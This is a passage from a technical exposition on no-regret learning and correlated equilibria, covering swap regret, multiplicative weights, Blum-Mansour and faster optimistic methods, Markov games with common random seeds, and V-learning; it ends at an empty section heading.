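Swap regret is how much more the player would have earned by applying the best swap function $\phi$ to the actions played:

$$\max_\phi \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_a x^t(a)\,\big[u^t(\phi(a)) - u^t(a)\big].$$

If two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, they tie every round. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Any fixed move would have won once, lost once and tied once, so each player's external regret is 0. But a player who had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won all three rounds, so each player's swap regret is 3.

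External regret can be negative, because a player who changes actions at the right times may do better than any fixed action, but swap regret is never negative, because one of the swap functions leaves every action unchanged.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Let $p$ be the record of joint play, the average of the distributions that the players used in the $T$ rounds:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T x_1^t(a_1) \cdots x_n^t(a_n).$$

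Hartline pictures a mediator who picks one of the past rounds at random and recommends what the players did in it. If player $i$ commits to a fixed action $b$ while the others obey this mediator, the expected gain is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_i^t(b) - v_i^t\big],$$

which is at most player $i$'s external regret divided by $T$. If every player's average external regret is at most ε, no commitment gains more than ε, so the record is an ε-CCE. Replacing $b$ with $\phi(a_i)$ gives the same result for swap regret: if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record is an ε-CE. Both statements also hold in reverse.

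Players randomise independently within each round, but an average of product distributions need not be a product distribution. If two drivers in Chicken take turns daring, each round has a definite outcome, but the average over rounds puts probability 1/2 on each of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver dares. The drivers could not produce this distribution by randomising independently in a single round.

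The record of play approaches equilibrium, but the players' round-by-round strategies may never converge. Even after a million rounds, the latest strategies need not be close to any kind of equilibrium.

The lower bound of order $\log^2 N/ε^4$ on the number of action combinations in some approximate CE limits the number of rounds when the record consists only of the actions the players drew. It does not limit the number of rounds here, because a round in which players mix adds a whole product distribution to the record.

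### Multiplicative weights

Choosing whichever action has earned the most so far can fail badly, as can any rule that makes the next action predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict the player's move wins every round, but at least one fixed move would have averaged a tie or better against the same sequence of opponent moves. So the player's average regret never falls below 1, half of the payoff range.

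Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge or exponential weights, replaces the abrupt choice of the leading action with a gradual shift. The player starts with equal probabilities and updates them after each round:

$$x^{t+1}(a) = \frac{x^t(a)\,e^{η u^t(a)}}{\sum_b x^t(b)\,e^{η u^t(b)}}.$$

The learning rate $η > 0$ controls how fast the probabilities change. With a high rate, the player adopts a good action quickly but is easily misled by a few unusual rounds.

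To bound the regret, give each action a weight of 1 at the start and multiply it by $e^{η u^t(a)}$ after each round, so that probabilities are proportional to weights. In round $t$ the total weight grows by a factor of

$$\sum_a x^t(a)\,e^{η u^t(a)} \le e^{η v^t + η^2/8},$$

by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random numbers between 0 and 1. The total starts at $m$. At the end it is at least the weight of the best fixed action, which is $e^{ηB}$ if that action would have earned $B$ in total. With $V$ for the player's own total, $e^{ηB} \le m\,e^{ηV + η^2T/8}$. Taking logarithms,

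$$B - V \le \frac{\ln m}{η} + \frac{ηT}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $η = \sqrt{8 \ln m/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T \ln m/2}$. The bound holds however the other players behave, even if they try to maximise this player's regret.

The average regret is therefore at most ε once $T \ge \ln m/(2ε^2)$. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, this takes about 11,500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.04. With a million actions, it takes about 69,000 rounds, only six times as many. The number of players does not appear in the formula, so ten players with ten actions each also reach a 0.01-CCE within about 11,500 rounds, although their payoff table has ten billion cells.

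However, high accuracy requires many rounds. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds, and at ε = $10^{-10}$ the formula gives about $10^{20}$. The ellipsoid method's running time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that players learn what every action would have earned, but often they see only the payoff of the action they took. The usual remedy, which Hartline describes, is to divide the observed payoff by the probability with which the player chose that action, and to record zero for all the others. These estimates are correct on average, because an action chosen one time in ten counts ten times as much when chosen. They are also noisy, and the player has to keep trying every action now and then. The best bound that Hartline quotes for this method is an expected average regret of at most $2.63\sqrt{m \ln m/T}$. With ten actions, this guarantees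 an expected average regret of at most ε = 0.01 after about 1.6 million rounds.

### Blum and Mansour's reduction

Low external regret guarantees only a CCE. One way to get low swap regret is to run multiplicative weights over swap functions instead of actions, but with ten actions there are already ten billion of them. In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method that needs just one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each action:

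1. In each round, the copy for action $a$ outputs a mixed strategy $q_a^t$, its suggestion for what to play in place of $a$.
2. The player uses a mixed strategy $x^t$ that satisfies $x^t(b) = \sum_a x^t(a)\,q_a^t(b)$ for every action $b$.
3. After the round, the copy for $a$ receives the payoffs $x^t(a)\,u^t$, scaled down by the probability with which the player used $a$.

The second step requires a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which is also used to prove that every game has a CE. Suppose that in Chicken the copy for "yield" assigns probability 0.2 to daring, and the copy for "dare" assigns probability 0.3 to yielding. The player then yields with probability 0.6 and dares with probability 0.4, because $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4 \times 0.3$. Picking a copy with these probabilities and drawing an action from its distribution gives yielding the same probability, $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4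 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

If each copy has external regret at most $R$, then the copy for $a$ does nearly as well as the fixed action $\phi(a)$ for any swap function $\phi$:

$$\sum_t x^t(a)\,u^t(\phi(a)) - \sum_t x^t(a) \sum_b q_a^t(b)\,u^t(b) \le R.$$

When we sum this over all $a$, stationarity makes the subtracted terms add up to what the player earned, so the player's swap regret is at most $mR$.

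This bound is loose because the copies share each round. A sharper analysis gives an average swap regret of at most $2\sqrt{m \ln m/T}$, which requires about 920,000 rounds with ten actions and ε = 0.01. The equivalent bound for external regret, $2\sqrt{\ln m/T}$, has the same loose constant and gives 92,000, so the stronger equilibrium takes ten times as long with ten actions and would take a million times as long with a million.

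### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a simpler rule in 2000. A player calculates how much they would have gained by using each other action in all the rounds where they used their latest one. They switch to each better alternative with a probability proportional to that gain, averaged over all rounds so far, and otherwise repeat their latest action.

Suppose a driver in Chicken has just yielded, and has yielded in 60 of the 100 rounds so far. The other driver yielded in 45 of those 60 rounds and dared in 15. Daring instead would have gained 1 point in each of the 45 and lost 2 in each of the 15, for a net gain of 15 points, or 0.15 per round over all 100 rounds. The driver divides this average by a constant, large enough to keep switching probabilities small, to get the probability of daring next time. If the constant is 15, that probability is 0.01. If all players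 follow this rule, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria, but need not converge to any one equilibrium.

A version for external regret is even easier to analyse. Let $R(a)$ be what the player would have gained so far by always playing $a$, or zero if there is no gain. The player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $R(a)$. In each round, the difference $u^t(a) - v^t$ between an action's payoff and the player's own has mean zero under these probabilities. The sum of the squares of the $R(a)$ therefore grows by at most $m$ per round, so no $R(a)$ exceeds $\sqrt{mT}$ after $T$ rounds. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, this gives 100,000 rounds, more than for multiplicative weights, but the player has no learning rate to set.

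### Faster convergence when everyone learns

Against an arbitrary opponent, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{T}$. If payoffs come from coin tosses, for example, the best action in hindsight beats the average by about that much, and no player can predict which action that will be. Payoffs are more predictable in a game where everyone uses the same gradual method. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, explain that an action's expected payoff changes only when the other players change their strategies, so if strategies move slowly, the last round's payoffs are a good prediction of the next round's.

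"Optimistic" algorithms use this by counting the latest round's payoffs twice, once as history and once as a forecast. In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that these algorithms reduce each player's external regret to order $T^{1/4}$, so the record approaches the set of CCE at rate $T^{-3/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Their proof bounds a player's regret by a constant, plus a term for how much the player's payoffs changed, minus a term for how much their strategy changed. One player's payoffs change only because other players' strategies do, so the last two kinds of term cancel when we add up the bounds, and the sum of all the regrets stays below a constant.

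A bound on the sum of the players' regrets does not bound each player's regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* that one player's negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. Swap regret avoids this problem because it is never negative. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call this observation "seemingly trivial" but make good use of it in their work on games played in steps.

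For CE, Xi Chen and Binghui Peng reached swap regret of order $T^{1/4}$ in 2020, according to *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026). Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues lowered it to order $\log T$ in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $O(\log T)$ Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (2022). For CCE, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina obtained external regret of order $\log T$ in *Cautious Optimism* (2025) by slowing the learning of any player who is doing much better than every fixed action. Slower learning does that player little harm and makes the game more predictable for the others.

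The number of actions matters more than these rates suggest. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, set the two results side by side, and extend the CCE rate to games played in steps. For a fixed number of players and up to constant factors, the rates are:

| Method | Equilibrium | ε after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | CCE | $\sqrt{\log m/T}$ |
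| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | CCE | $\log m/T^{3/4}$ |
| Soleymani and colleagues, 2025 | CCE | $(\log m)^2 \log T/T$ |
| Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026 | CCE | $\log m/T$ |
| Blum and Mansour, 2007 | CE | $\sqrt{m \log m/T}$ |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022 | CE | $m^{2.5} \log T/T$ |

With a million actions, $(\log m)^2$ is about 190 and $m^{2.5}$ is $10^{15}$.

In 2026 several groups removed the factor of $\log T$ for external regret, so that a player's total regret stays below a fixed number however long the game lasts. Liu and colleagues did this with forecasts based on many past rounds, and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently did the same in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*. Liu and colleagues' bound grows with the 21st power of the number of players, while the bound in the second paper grows with the cube. Soleymani and Piliouras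 forecast from the previous round's payoffs alone, and prove that each player's regret never exceeds $96\sqrt{n}\,(2 + \ln m)$.

For two players with ten actions each, this limit is about 584. Reaching ε = 0.01 then takes about 58,000 rounds, five times as many as under the bound for ordinary multiplicative weights. The new guarantee is better only when ε is below about 0.002. At ε = 0.0001, it requires 5.8 million rounds, compared with 115 million under the ordinary bound.

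Regret that stays constant over time can still be very large. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) reports a recent proof that the standard optimistic version of multiplicative weights, with a fixed learning rate, can have regret exponential in the number of players times the number of actions. Ha and Luo's own version, which slows down players who do too well, has the same order of regret as Soleymani and Piliouras's method.

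These fast rates all require every player to use a suitable method and to see exact expected payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues note that with less information, constant regret is impossible except in very special cases.

### Low swap regret with very many actions

Blum and Mansour's method needs more rounds than there are actions, which is infeasible when each action is a complete plan for a long game. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein (*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*) and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*) independently found methods that avoid this problem, and published them the following year. These methods reach average swap regret ε in about $(\log m/ε^2)^{O(1/ε)}$ rounds.

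The method runs copies of an external-regret algorithm at several speeds. Suppose the algorithm reaches average external regret $\delta$ in $M$ rounds, and let the game last $M^d$ rounds. With $M = 10$ and $d = 3$, the game lasts 1,000 rounds. A slow copy of the algorithm updates every 100 rounds, treating each block of 100 as a single round. A medium copy updates every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and a fast copy updates every round and restarts every 10. In each round, the player mixes the three copies' current strategies with equal weight.

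Number the speeds from 0 (slowest) to $d-1$ (fastest). Let $P_i$ be the average payoff of the strategies at speed $i$. Let $B_i$ be the average payoff of someone who could choose the best fixed action separately for each block of $M^{d-i}$ rounds. A copy at speed $i$ runs for one such block before it restarts, so $B_i - P_i \le δ$. Its strategy stays the same throughout each shorter block of $M^{d-i-1}$ rounds, so no swap function applied to it can earn more than the best fixed action in each of those blocks, which is $B_{i+1}$ on average. The player's average swap regret is therefore at most

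$$\frac1d \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} (B_{i+1} - P_i) = \frac1d \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} (B_i - P_i) + \frac{B_d - B_0}{d} \le δ + \frac1d.$$

The last step relies on payoffs being between 0 and 1. Changes in the environment can make a large difference at some speeds, but the differences across all $d$ speeds add up to at most 1.

The number of actions enters only through $M$, which grows with $\log m$. However, $d$ must exceed $1/ε$, and it appears as an exponent in the bound. With a million actions and an average swap regret of 0.5, three speeds suffice and the game takes about 15 million rounds, compared with 220 million by the bound for Blum and Mansour's method. For a swap regret of 0.1, the new method needs more than $10^{52}$ rounds even with the best number of speeds, while Blum and Mansour's needs 5.5 billion. The new reduction is therefore useful when the number of actions is very large and a crude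 approximation is enough.

Both groups prove that roughly this many rounds are necessary. Against a suitable adversary, any algorithm needs a number of rounds that is either nearly proportional to the number of actions or exponential in a power of $1/ε$. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a related lower bound in 2026 for players with large, structured sets of strategies.

### Why the same approach fails for Nash equilibrium

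In all these methods, a player's choices depend on the history of play and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell called such rules uncoupled. In 2003 they studied deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend smoothly on the players' current strategies. They proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one such equilibrium.

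A game with two players, two actions each and only a mixed equilibrium illustrates the idea. Let the row player use the first action with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, and let the equilibrium be $(p^*, q^*)$. As in Chicken, each player's equilibrium probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs. A small change in the column player's payoffs can therefore move the equilibrium to $(p', q^*)$ for any $p'$ near $p^*$. The row player's payoffs have not changed, so the row player still follows the same rule, which must stay at rest at the new equilibrium too.

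Each player therefore reacts only to errors in the other's probability. While the column player stays at $q^*$, for example, the row player's rule does not correct an error in $p$. To a first approximation, small errors then either grow or make the two strategies circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

Other uncoupled rules, such as random trial and error, do reach Nash equilibria, but not quickly in general. Peng and Rubinstein cite proofs that two players with $m$ actions, each of whom knows only their own payoffs, must exchange nearly $m^2$ bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium for some constant ε. Players who observe each other's actions learn only about $\log m$ bits per action, so they need very many rounds. Unlike PPAD-hardness, these lower bounds need no unproven assumption, and they hold even if each player has unlimited computing power. Peng and Rubinstein's method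 for finding an ε-CE with constant ε requires only a power of $\log m$ bits.

Low regret leads to Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where the marginals of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In other games, it may lead to a quite different outcome. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6. The row player starts with rock and the column player with scissors, and they take turns switching to a best response. Column switches to paper, row to scissors, column to rock, row to paper, column to scissors and row back to rock.

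Play has now gone through all six combinations that aren't ties, and the cycle repeats. The record of play converges to the uniform distribution over these six. Because that distribution is a CE, though not a Nash equilibrium, the players' average swap regret tends to zero.

### Learning as a prediction of behaviour

Unlike a fast algorithm alone, learning results give some reason to expect that real players could reach a CE or CCE. The players follow simple rules and need no mediator, common prior or knowledge of anyone else's payoffs. Hartline calls low regret "a lower bound on rationality", since players who always choose a best response also have low regret.

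Some evidence comes from online advertising auctions, where the same bidders compete repeatedly. Hartline reports that their bids tend to cycle and do not look like an equilibrium of a single auction. In 2015, Denis Nekipelov and colleagues proposed a way to analyse such data. For every alternative bid, an analyst calculates how many more or fewer advertisements the bidder would have won, and at what cost. Each alternative limits which combinations of regret and value per advertisement are consistent with the actual bids, and the analyst can pick the value that implies the least regret. Later researchers found that methods of this kind predict behaviour better than classical ones, both in laboratory data and when the supply of advertisements changes.

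Many of these bidders use software and take part in many auctions. The guarantees are much weaker for people who play only a few times. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, participants played 40 rounds of a game with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 9. Over that many rounds, even perfect use of multiplicative weights guarantees only that average regret is at most 0.84 points, more than half the difference between the payoffs from obeying their good and bad recommendations. The theorems give no useful guarantee for a game that people play only once.

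Low regret also narrows the record of play only to a large set. In Chicken, the drivers' average payoff could be anything from 3.6 to 5.25. Where play ends up depends on the learning rule and the starting point. The same two factors affect whether sellers' pricing algorithms arrive at collusive prices.

An opponent who understands the rule can influence the outcome as well. Hartline analyses a game in which a leader picks the row and a learner picks the column. With a small bonus set to 0.1, the payoffs are:

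| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the learner knows the strategy to which the leader has committed, the leader can earn no more than 0. Now suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights or a similar method, and the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose cumulative payoff to the learner reaches 50, while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. After about 50 rounds of Down, Left's total has fallen back to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total doesn't return to 0 until the last round. The leader earns 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over all 1,000 rounds.

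The learner has almost no external regret, because no fixed action would have done better over the 1,000 rounds. The leader has none either, so the record of play is an approximate CCE, which the leader has steered to its own advantage. But the learner's swap regret is large, since replacing Right with Middle would have gained about 450. Hartline presents the general result that, against a player with low swap regret, no leader can do better in the long run than by openly committing to a strategy.

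Players who expect to meet such opponents therefore have a reason to use methods with low swap regret, which makes CE a more plausible prediction than CCE for them. But with ten actions, the bounds above require ten times as many rounds for low swap regret as for low external regret, and the ratio grows with the number of actions.

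## Correlated policies with a common random seed

In the repeated games above, every round was the same game. In a Markov game, the players' actions also affect which situation they face next, so a player may accept a low payoff now to reach a better position later. Because players make a sequence of decisions, the definitions of CE and CCE have to specify what a player knows at each one.

### Markov games and policies

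An episodic Markov game lasts for $H$ steps. At each step $h$, all $n$ players see the current state $s_h$, one of $S$ possible states, and simultaneously choose actions that form the joint action $a_h$. Player $i$ then receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn from $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. Every episode starts from the same state $s_1$. A normal-form game is a Markov game with one state and one step.

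The value function gives player $i$'s expected total reward when everyone follows the joint policy $π$:

$$V_i^{π}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{π}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

Total rewards lie between 0 and $H$, and ε refers to that scale here.

In principle, the methods for ordinary games still apply if we treat each complete plan as a single action. But with ten states, ten steps and ten actions, each player has $10^{100}$ plans, even if we count only plans whose actions depend only on the current state and step.

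Jin and colleagues define a policy for player $i$ as a set of $H$ functions, one for each step. Each function takes a random draw $ω$ and the history $τ_h = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, s_h)$, which ends with the current state, and returns an action:

$$a_{i,h} = π_{i,h}(ω, τ_h).$$

The seed $ω$ is drawn once, before the first step, and stays fixed for the whole episode. It can contain a separate random number for each step, so the player can still randomise independently each time. It can also contain numbers that the policy reuses across steps, which correlates the player's actions over time. A Markov policy depends only on the step and the current state, and its randomness is independent across steps.

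In a product policy, written $π_1 \times \dots \times π_n$, $ω$ consists of independent parts $ω_1, \dots, ω_n$, and player $i$'s policy uses only $ω_i$. In a correlated policy, written $π_1 \odot \dots \odot π_n$, every player's policy receives the same $ω$, called the common random seed.

A common seed can replace a mediator's private recommendations. In Chicken, let $ω$ be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Under their policies, the row driver dares only if $ω = 3$, and the column driver dares only if $ω = 4$. Half the time, both drivers yield, and otherwise exactly one dares. This is the correlated equilibrium in which each driver's expected payoff is 5.25.

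In another version of the definition, the seed and the history select a probability distribution over combinations of actions, and the players jointly draw a combination from it at every step. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) uses this version, as do Yorulmaz and Basar. The players could make all of these draws in advance and include them in $ω$, so both versions allow the same patterns of play.

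*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses an intermediate version, in which the common seed and the history give each player a mixed strategy and the players then draw their actions independently. Someone who can read the seed $ω$ learns only the probabilities of each player's actions, whereas in the version of Jin and colleagues they learn what everyone will do in every situation.

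### What a deviating player may use

For CCE, a deviating player replaces their policy with a new one that may depend on the whole history but must be independent of $ω$. The best such policy earns

$$V_i^{\dagger, π_{-i}}(s_1) = \max_{π_i'} V_i^{π_i' \times π_{-i}}(s_1),$$

where $π_{-i}$ is the joint policy of the other players, who still share the seed among themselves. A correlated policy $π$ is an ε-CCE if $V_i^{\dagger, π_{-i}}(s_1) - V_i^{π}(s_1) \le ε$ for every player $i$. Some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum, so a deviating player has no need to randomise.

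For CE, the player keeps the original policy as an adviser. A strategy modification $φ_i$ is a set of functions, one for each step, that take the history and the recommended action and return the action to play instead:

$$a_{i,h} = φ_{i,h}\big(τ_h,\; π_{i,h}(ω, τ_h)\big).$$

At each step, the player sees only the action recommended for that step, not $ω$. A player who disobeys still receives recommendations, which then depend on the resulting history. The policy $π$ is an ε-CE if no player can gain more than ε from any strategy modification.

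Strategy modifications are at least as powerful as the deviations in a CCE. The best CCE deviation is a deterministic policy independent of $ω$, and a strategy modification can reproduce it by ignoring the recommended action. Every CE is therefore a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE for the same reason as in ordinary games.

The history matters because it can reveal part of the seed. Suppose two players play matching pennies twice, and at each step player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. The seed determines which side player 2 shows at both steps, while player 1's policy tosses a new fair coin each time. Player 1 wins each step with probability 1/2, for an expected total of 1. Player 1's recommendation at the second step is a new toss, so it contains no information about player 2's move, but player 2's first move reveals the second. By copying that first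 move, player 1 wins the second step for certain and raises the expected total to 1.5.

This policy is therefore neither a CE nor a CCE. But Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*, let strategy modifications depend only on the step, the state and the recommended action. Under that definition the policy counts as a CE, because player 1 cannot base a deviation on the first move. Since their CCE allows deviations that depend on history, a CE in their sense need not be a CCE. Cai and colleagues allow modifications to depend on the history and point out that ruling this out gives a weaker equilibrium.

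### If players can read the seed

In the Chicken example, the drivers' policies use $ω$, but the drivers must not see it, just as they must not hear each other's recommendations from a mediator.

Suppose everyone can read $ω$, and it selects a mixed strategy for each player, as in the version used by Cai and colleagues. The seed is then a public signal, so the policies it selects must form a Nash equilibrium for every value of $ω$ that can occur. If $ω$ determines the actions themselves, as in the version used by Jin and colleagues, the equilibrium must also be pure, and rock-paper-scissors has none.

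Computing such a policy remains hard even if players are allowed small gains from reading the seed. If no player can gain more than $ε$ on average, the total gain of all $n$ players is at most $nε$ on average. By Markov's inequality, the total gain is at most $2nε$ for at least half of the draws, and each of those draws selects a $2nε$-approximate Nash equilibrium. An efficient algorithm for computing the policy could therefore be used to find an approximate Nash equilibrium by drawing a few seeds, but finding one is PPAD-hard for small $ε$, even in one-step games.

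The efficient algorithms for Markov games therefore depend on the seed staying hidden from anyone who might use it to deviate. A program can receive the seed and act on it, but the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds if the program's owner can inspect the seed and then change the program before play starts.

### A game in which seeing the plan matters

A player who sees only their own recommendations can also learn too much if they see them too early. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an example with two steps. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop, which pays player 1 5/4, or to enter a second step. There, both players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They want to go together, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky:

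| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let the seed be a fair coin. Player 1 always enters, and then both players go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each player earns 3/2 on average.

This policy is a CCE because each player averages 3/2 by following it and would earn less by deviating without access to the coin. Player 1 would earn 5/4 by stopping, average 1 by entering and always choosing Bach, or average 1/2 by entering and always choosing Stravinsky. Player 2 would average 1/2 by always choosing Bach and 1 by always choosing Stravinsky.

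It is also a CE if recommendations arrive one step at a time. At the first step, player 1 always hears "enter", which gives no information about the coin, so entering is still worth 3/2. At the second step, a player who hears "Bach" or "Stravinsky" knows that the other player is going there too, so both obey.

Now suppose that player 1 sees the whole plan before the first step. If the plan is to enter and choose Bach, player 1 earns 2 by following it. If the plan is to enter and choose Stravinsky, player 1 earns only 1 by following it and prefers to stop and take 5/4. Stopping gains 1/4 in the second case, which occurs half the time, so the average gain is 1/8. The policy is therefore not a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), in which each player sees their whole recommended plan before play starts and still has no reason to deviate.

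Showing players their plans also rules out any compromise between the two concerts. Player 1 can never earn more than 1 by planning to enter and choose Stravinsky, so in an NFCE player 1 enters only when planning to choose Bach. If player 1 sometimes enters, player 2's best reply is to choose Bach. Every NFCE of this game therefore ends with player 1 stopping or with both players at the Bach concert. Player 2 earns at most 1 when player 1 enters, compared with an average of 3/2 when the coin decides and the players do not see their plans in advance.

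| What a player knows when deviating | Nobody gains by deviating in a | Most that player 1 can gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The history | CCE | Nothing |
| The history and each recommendation as its step arrives | CE | Nothing |
| Their own whole plan, before the first step | NFCE | 1/8 |
| The seed, before the first step | Mixture of Nash equilibria | 1/8 |

The last row assumes that any randomness not in the seed is independent across players. The right concept depends on how players receive the advice. An NFCE suits a traffic coordinator who sends each self-driving car its complete routing policy before departure, since the car can inspect the whole policy before deciding whether to follow it. The coordinator then need not keep later instructions secret or stay in contact during the trip. A coordinator who can reveal each turn only when the car reaches it needs only the weaker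 CE condition. Earlier algorithms for Markov games achieve only such weaker conditions, as Anagnostides and colleagues note, and computing an NFCE raises its own difficulties.

### V-learning

V-learning lets players find a CE or CCE of a Markov game they do not know in advance. Jin and colleagues built on an earlier version for two-player zero-sum games. During training, each player sees only the states and their own actions and rewards. Mao and Başar emphasise that a player need not even know that other players exist.

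Many earlier methods estimate the value of each combination of actions in each state. With ten players and ten actions each, this requires ten billion numbers per player for every state and step. In V-learning, each player estimates only one number $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, the expected total reward from there to the end of the episode. The player chooses actions using a separate bandit algorithm for each state and step, which is a no-regret learning rule that uses only the payoff of the action taken.

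#### The update

Suppose a player visits state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, receives a reward $r$, and moves to state $s'$. The player updates the estimate by

$$\tilde V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-α_t)\,\tilde V_h(s) + α_t\,\big[r + V_{h+1}(s') + β_t\big], \qquad α_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

and sets $V_h(s)$ to the smaller of $\tilde V_h(s)$ and $H + 1 - h$, the most that the player could still earn. The bonus $β_t$ is large for states the player has rarely visited, which encourages exploration. The bandit algorithm for this state and step receives a loss of $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for the action taken, and adjusts its mixed strategy.

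For example, let $H = 10$ and suppose this is the 100th visit to a state at step 3. Then $α_t = 11/110 = 0.1$. If the old estimate is 6, the reward 0.5, the next state's estimate 4.7 and the bonus 0.2, the new estimate is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 5.4 = 5.94$. The loss is $(10 - 0.5 - 4.7)/10 = 0.48$.

V-learning gives recent visits much more weight than an ordinary average, which would give the 100th visit a weight of 0.01. In this example, the latest 50 visits have about 99.9% of the total weight. Updates from earlier visits were based on worse estimates of what would happen at later steps, and an ordinary average would keep those errors for much longer.

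#### Replaying the past

After $K$ episodes of training, the players turn their records into a correlated policy. This is the only stage that needs a common seed. Somebody broadcasts the seed once, before play starts, and the players then proceed as follows:

1. The seed picks one of the $K$ training episodes at random, say episode $k$.
2. At each step, the players look up the visits to the current state at that step in episodes before $k$. If there were $t$ of them, the seed picks the $i$-th with probability $α_t^i = α_i \prod_{j=i+1}^t (1-α_j)$, the weight of that visit in the value estimate.
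3. Each player uses the mixed strategy that they had in that state and step during the chosen episode.
4. The chosen episode becomes the new $k$ for the next step.

For example, the seed might pick episode 700 at the start and then episode 650 for the first step. Every player then uses their first-step strategy from episode 650. If the game moves to a state that the players had visited at step 2 in 40 episodes before episode 650, the seed picks one of these 40, perhaps episode 612, and every player uses their second-step strategy from that episode.

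All players see the same states and have the same seed, so they always pick the same episode without communicating again. Each player must still sample their action from the replayed strategies independently of the others, so $ω$ includes separate random numbers for each player as well as the shared part. In two-player zero-sum games, the players don't need the shared part, because each can replay their own records with an independent seed and the resulting product policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

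The players pick earlier and earlier episodes because training produced the estimates this way. In episode 650, the update at step 1 used the current estimates for step 2, which came from earlier episodes. Apart from the bonuses, the final estimate for $s_1$ therefore estimates the replayed policy's return.

With the bonuses, the estimate is also very likely to be at least as high as what any CCE deviation could earn. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each state and step, the bandit algorithm's low regret means that no fixed action would have done much better against the strategies the other players used there, and the next step's estimates are already upper bounds on what the deviator could earn later. The estimate exceeds the policy's own value only by errors and bonuses that shrink with more training, so after enough episodes no deviation gains more than ε, and the policy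 is an ε-CCE.

To obtain a CE instead, each player replaces the bandit algorithms with versions that have low swap regret. The rest of the method stays the same.

#### Why the seed picks a new episode at every step

A simpler method would be to pick one training episode and replay it from start to finish, so that the players follow the record of play as in an ordinary repeated game. But a deviating player could work out from the first few steps which episode the others were replaying and play a best response from then on, much like player 1 in the matching pennies example.

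Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, turn this idea into a proof. They take a two-player normal-form game and build a Markov game in which the players repeat it many times. Suppose that in a CCE of the Markov game, the common seed picks one of $T$ product Markov policies at random, where $T$ is not exponentially large. A deviating player can then learn to predict the opponent's strategy almost as well as if they knew which policy the seed had picked. If none of the policies ever used an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, one of the players could gain by exploiting these predictions. So at least one policy must contain such an equilibrium at some step, and checking every policy, state and step would find it.

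The strategies that players use while training with V-learning therefore do not have low regret in general, unless PPAD equals P. Only the replayed policy is an approximate CCE. By Foster and colleagues' upper bound, writing this policy as a mixture of product policies, each used for a whole episode, could take as many as $K^{KHS+1}$ of them, so this argument does not give an efficient way to find Nash equilibria.

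### How much experience the players need

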